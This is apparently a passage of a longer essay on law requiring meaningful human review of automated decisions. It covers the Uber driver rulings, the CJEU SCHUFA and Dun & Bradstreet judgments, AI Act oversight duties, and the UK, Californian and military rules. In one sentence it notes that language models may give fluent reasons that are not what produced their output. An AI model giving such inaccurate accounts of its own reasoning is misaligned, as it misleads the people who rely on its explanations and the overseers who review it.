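Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

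If a city's aid office sends out refusals automatically unless a caseworker stops them, and nobody reads the file of a mother who lost her job, the decision to refuse her is solely automated. The city would probably need a law that authorises it, because she has no contract with the office, and someone who needs money for food can hardly consent freely. If a caseworker signs each refusal, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, depending on how much the caseworker has to do.

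According to guidelines from European data protection authorities, a person's involvement in a decision must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Metikoš (2023) summarises this position in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time").

### Uber's drivers

The fullest test of that standard came from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. The first rulings, in 2021, reached different conclusions. Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands* reported that an Amsterdam court did not accept that Uber had suspended drivers without human input. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported another ruling, in which the court treated the dismissals as solely automated and ordered Uber to restore the accounts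 within a week. But this was a default judgment, as the union behind the case acknowledged in *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate 'robo-fired' drivers*. The court had not heard a defence, so the ruling gives little guidance on what real review involves.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the question properly in April 2023. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. Uber told them that its decision was final, and in three of the messages it did not say what the driver had allegedly done. Uber argued that its software only raised the suspicion, by checking drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules, and that two employees on its risk team then made the decision under protocols that required them to consider other facts.

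The court wanted to know how the two employees had influenced the outcome, and Uber did not explain. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team in Kraków had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation. Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court found that Uber had broken Article 22 in three of the four cases. The fourth driver lost because nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible.

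The court looked for signs that a person had learned information the software did not have and could have acted on it. It did not ask whether the risk team was right about the fraud. Looking for such signs is sensible because caseworkers and hotline staff are most useful when they have their own information. However, an interview is imperfect proof, because a company could interview every driver and ignore the answers. A record of drivers who kept their accounts because of what they said would be better proof.

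The drivers also wanted to know why they had lost their accounts. In its rulings that day on Uber and Ola, another ride company, the court required the companies to disclose the factors in a decision and their weights at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record of the case by the EU agency Eurofound, puts the penalty payments at 584,000 euros.

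Metikoš criticises one part of the court's reasoning, its holding that people have this right to an explanation only when a decision is solely automated. The wording of the GDPR allows a broader reading, which the Austrian data protection authority had adopted in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, an aid office that gives its caseworkers a real role owes the retired couple less of an explanation than an office that leaves the decision to the software, even if both offices use the same ranking and it puts the couple near the bottom.

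In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over a different practice. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, says Uber deactivated drivers' accounts with a "complete absence of human intervention", temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine is a regulator's decision, not a court ruling, and it may change because Uber said it would appeal.

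In a separate, broader collective claim in 2026, the foundation WIE International accused Uber of breaking Article 22 each time software sets a driver's pay or decides which driver gets a ride. If a court agreed, Uber could hardly have a person review every ride, so it would have to fit one of the three exceptions or change how it allocates work.

### Scores that all but settle the outcome

In the Uber case, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company. When they belong to different companies, each can claim that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA.

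Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a case in which a lender refused someone credit because of a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. SCHUFA gave only a general description, treated the weights as a trade secret, and argued that it supplied a number and the lender made the decision. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

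Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Only the first condition was in real doubt. The CJEU held that producing a score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without protection, since the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU then returned the case to Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exemption allowed such scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

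The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal, and did not itself investigate how the lender's staff worked. It also did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A percentage alone would not work well, because even an attentive reviewer approves nearly everything when a system is rarely wrong. An office that wants to defend its reviewers therefore needs records of what they did when the system was wrong.

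The judgment also affects software suppliers. If caseworkers almost always follow the supplier's ranking, the supplier could count as making the decision under Article 22, and the mother could demand an explanation from both the supplier and the city.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it. The agency would not fully explain the assessment. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that some of the information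 is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out the priority that put the retired couple last. The couple have a better argument under the words "principles actually applied", since favouring households that one grant can rescue is surely one of the principles behind their refusal. The word "actually" also matters for language models, because the fluent reasons they give may not be what produced the result.

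### The AI Act's list for overseers

The GDPR question usually comes up after a complaint, whereas the AI Act sets duties that providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) have to meet before and during use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, so the aid office's ranking would almost certainly fall under it. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

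Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the full article, which lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do.

| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean in the aid office |
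|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The caseworker knows that wage records may be a month old |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept proposals, and that she may too |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a low rank can mean "unlikely to recover with one grant" and not "less needy" |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can move the mother up the list |
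| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can hold the letters without leaving urgent cases unanswered |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must build human oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Both duties are flexible, because Article 14 requires measures only "as appropriate and proportionate".

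The second item is the weakest because people can be aware of a bias and still be swayed by it. In the hiring experiment, warning people that the model was biased made no measurable difference. A provider could plausibly claim to meet this item by displaying a similar warning, even if it changed nobody's decisions.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on liability for AI, notes that Article 14 of the AI Act requires a human to be able to override the system, but not to be present. The letters that go out at five o'clock could therefore satisfy Article 14, provided that caseworkers can see the list, understand it and stop it in time. Under the GDPR, however, each letter that nobody reads before it goes out is still a solely automated decision. An office that considers only the AI Act could conclude that this kind of supervision is enough, and then lose a case like Uber's.

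The Act has stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer notices 30 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, 49 per cent of false matches would get past both, compared with 70 per cent for one reviewer. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both reviewers look at the same two faces and know that the system reported a match. The check works best if neither reviewer knows the other's decision when making their own.

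EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation, so the waiver removes much of the protection where people most need it.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, which was missing from the draft Act when Metikoš wrote. Someone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III uses where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, but only if EU law does not already provide it. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the retired couple could ask for an explanation even after a caseworker had carefully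 reviewed their file.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, has delayed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start. Article 86 may also be hard to use during the delay, because the right it grants depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk. The GDPR still applies, and Uber's drivers have already won under it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* overlooks this when it concludes that, until late 2027, contracts will settle whether a human fallback is real, if anything does.

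### Proving that oversight works

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14 of the EU AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. With empirical testing, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it even if its overseers catch no errors. Testing measures what the Act is meant to achieve, but it costs more and requires experimental expertise, and its results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update.

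Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once, so a tester has to know which one applies. Nobody has defined how well an overseer must understand a system's limits. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available. Small businesses may avoid useful systems because they cannot tell whether they comply. Standards bodies were still working on the details in 2025, and in November 2026 McClune (2026) still complained in an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says how to comply.

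Langer and colleagues suggest a compromise of starting with a checklist and adding empirical tests if the result is unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. For example, the developers who approved 97 per cent of a coding agent's prompts had full authority to refuse, a plain description of each command and a way to stop the agent. It would be safer to decide whether to test based on how much harm a missed mistake could do.

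The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, explains why good paperwork can hide poor oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions. Two are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three others are that the people overseeing the system know what to do, are able to do it, and have appropriate intentions.

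The other seven assumptions are about how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision is not automated if someone supervises it, and that the supervisor has the authority to decide and the tools to override the system. They also assume that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system.

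The EDPS illustrates these with cases, and the Polish employment service is the most useful for an aid office. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The software allowed overrides, as Article 14 would require, so an auditor who inspected only the screen would have missed that those managers had taken away the authority Article 26 would require.

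In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for welfare repayments, but managers rewarded them for the number of notices they issued. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, although the staff were mostly doing what their employer wanted. Green's criticism that human oversight can protect a flawed system also applies, because the formal review made the debts look checked.

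The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated when operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and to apply effective oversight accordingly. This would put the burden of proof on the same party as the Amsterdam court did. But the EDPS paper does not interpret the law, so ignoring its advice is not in itself illegal.

### Britain, California and weapons

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR because it lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health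 records. A British aid office could therefore lawfully automate more refusals and have a person review only those that families challenge. Families who don't know they can challenge a refusal would benefit least.

California legislators have tried to stop employers from firing workers based solely on software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to that effect in October 2025, and legislators took up the ban again in 2026. Under the vetoed bill, an employer that relied mainly on software would have needed a person to gather and review other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The Amsterdam court found a similar review missing at Uber, but the bill would have required it before the dismissal.

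The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define an appropriate level or require a person to approve each target, so it is compatible with Santoro's view that people should mainly set the thresholds. It also requires realistic weapons testing and operator training, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without Congress.

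No treaty sets a common standard for human oversight of autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed these weapons since 2017 under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its mandate ran to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding agreement by 2026, but states had not adopted one by that autumn. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text that most others support.

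For now, the general law of war governs reviewers like the officers who described Lavender. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Most states accept this duty as customary law, even if they have not joined the treaty that spells it out. The duty sets no minimum time for a check and does not require a person to make it. If the 20-second reviews happened as the officers said, their legality would depend largely on whether a fuller check was feasible. A fuller check seems more likely to be feasible when commanders plan an attack in advance than when soldiers return fire.

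### Evidence of presence and evidence of effect

These rules differ in what an organisation has to be able to prove about its reviewers.

| Rule | What the organisation has to show |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as the Amsterdam court applied it | A person had a real influence on this particular decision |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system, and have the training and authority to do so |
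| AI Act two-person check | Two qualified people separately confirmed the match |
| UK act of 2025 | A person was meaningfully involved, or the safeguards were in place |
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon passed realistic tests, and its operators had training |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of AI errors that human reviewers must catch. Article 14 comes closest among the civilian rules because it requires effective oversight and states its purpose, which a future standard could turn into a test. The weapons directive requires tests, but mainly of whether the weapon works as its commanders intend, which does not show whether an operator would notice a wrong target.

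Article 22 can favour the less accurate arrangement. The office complies if caseworkers telephone every family, even if they then make more mistakes than the ranking would have made alone, but it needs an exception to send out the ranking's more accurate decisions unread. This makes sense if Article 22 is meant to ensure that somebody listens to the family and can change the result. It makes less sense as a way to reduce mistakes, which is how politicians often defend human review.

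The aid office could plant test files and collect better evidence than any of these rules requires. But if caseworkers caught only 14 per cent of the errors, the office would have written proof of its failure, which a refused family's lawyer might obtain. An office that had never run such tests could still point to its training records and stop button. Unless the law requires testing, or courts start to count the lack of it against an organisation, a cautious legal department has a reason to advise against it.
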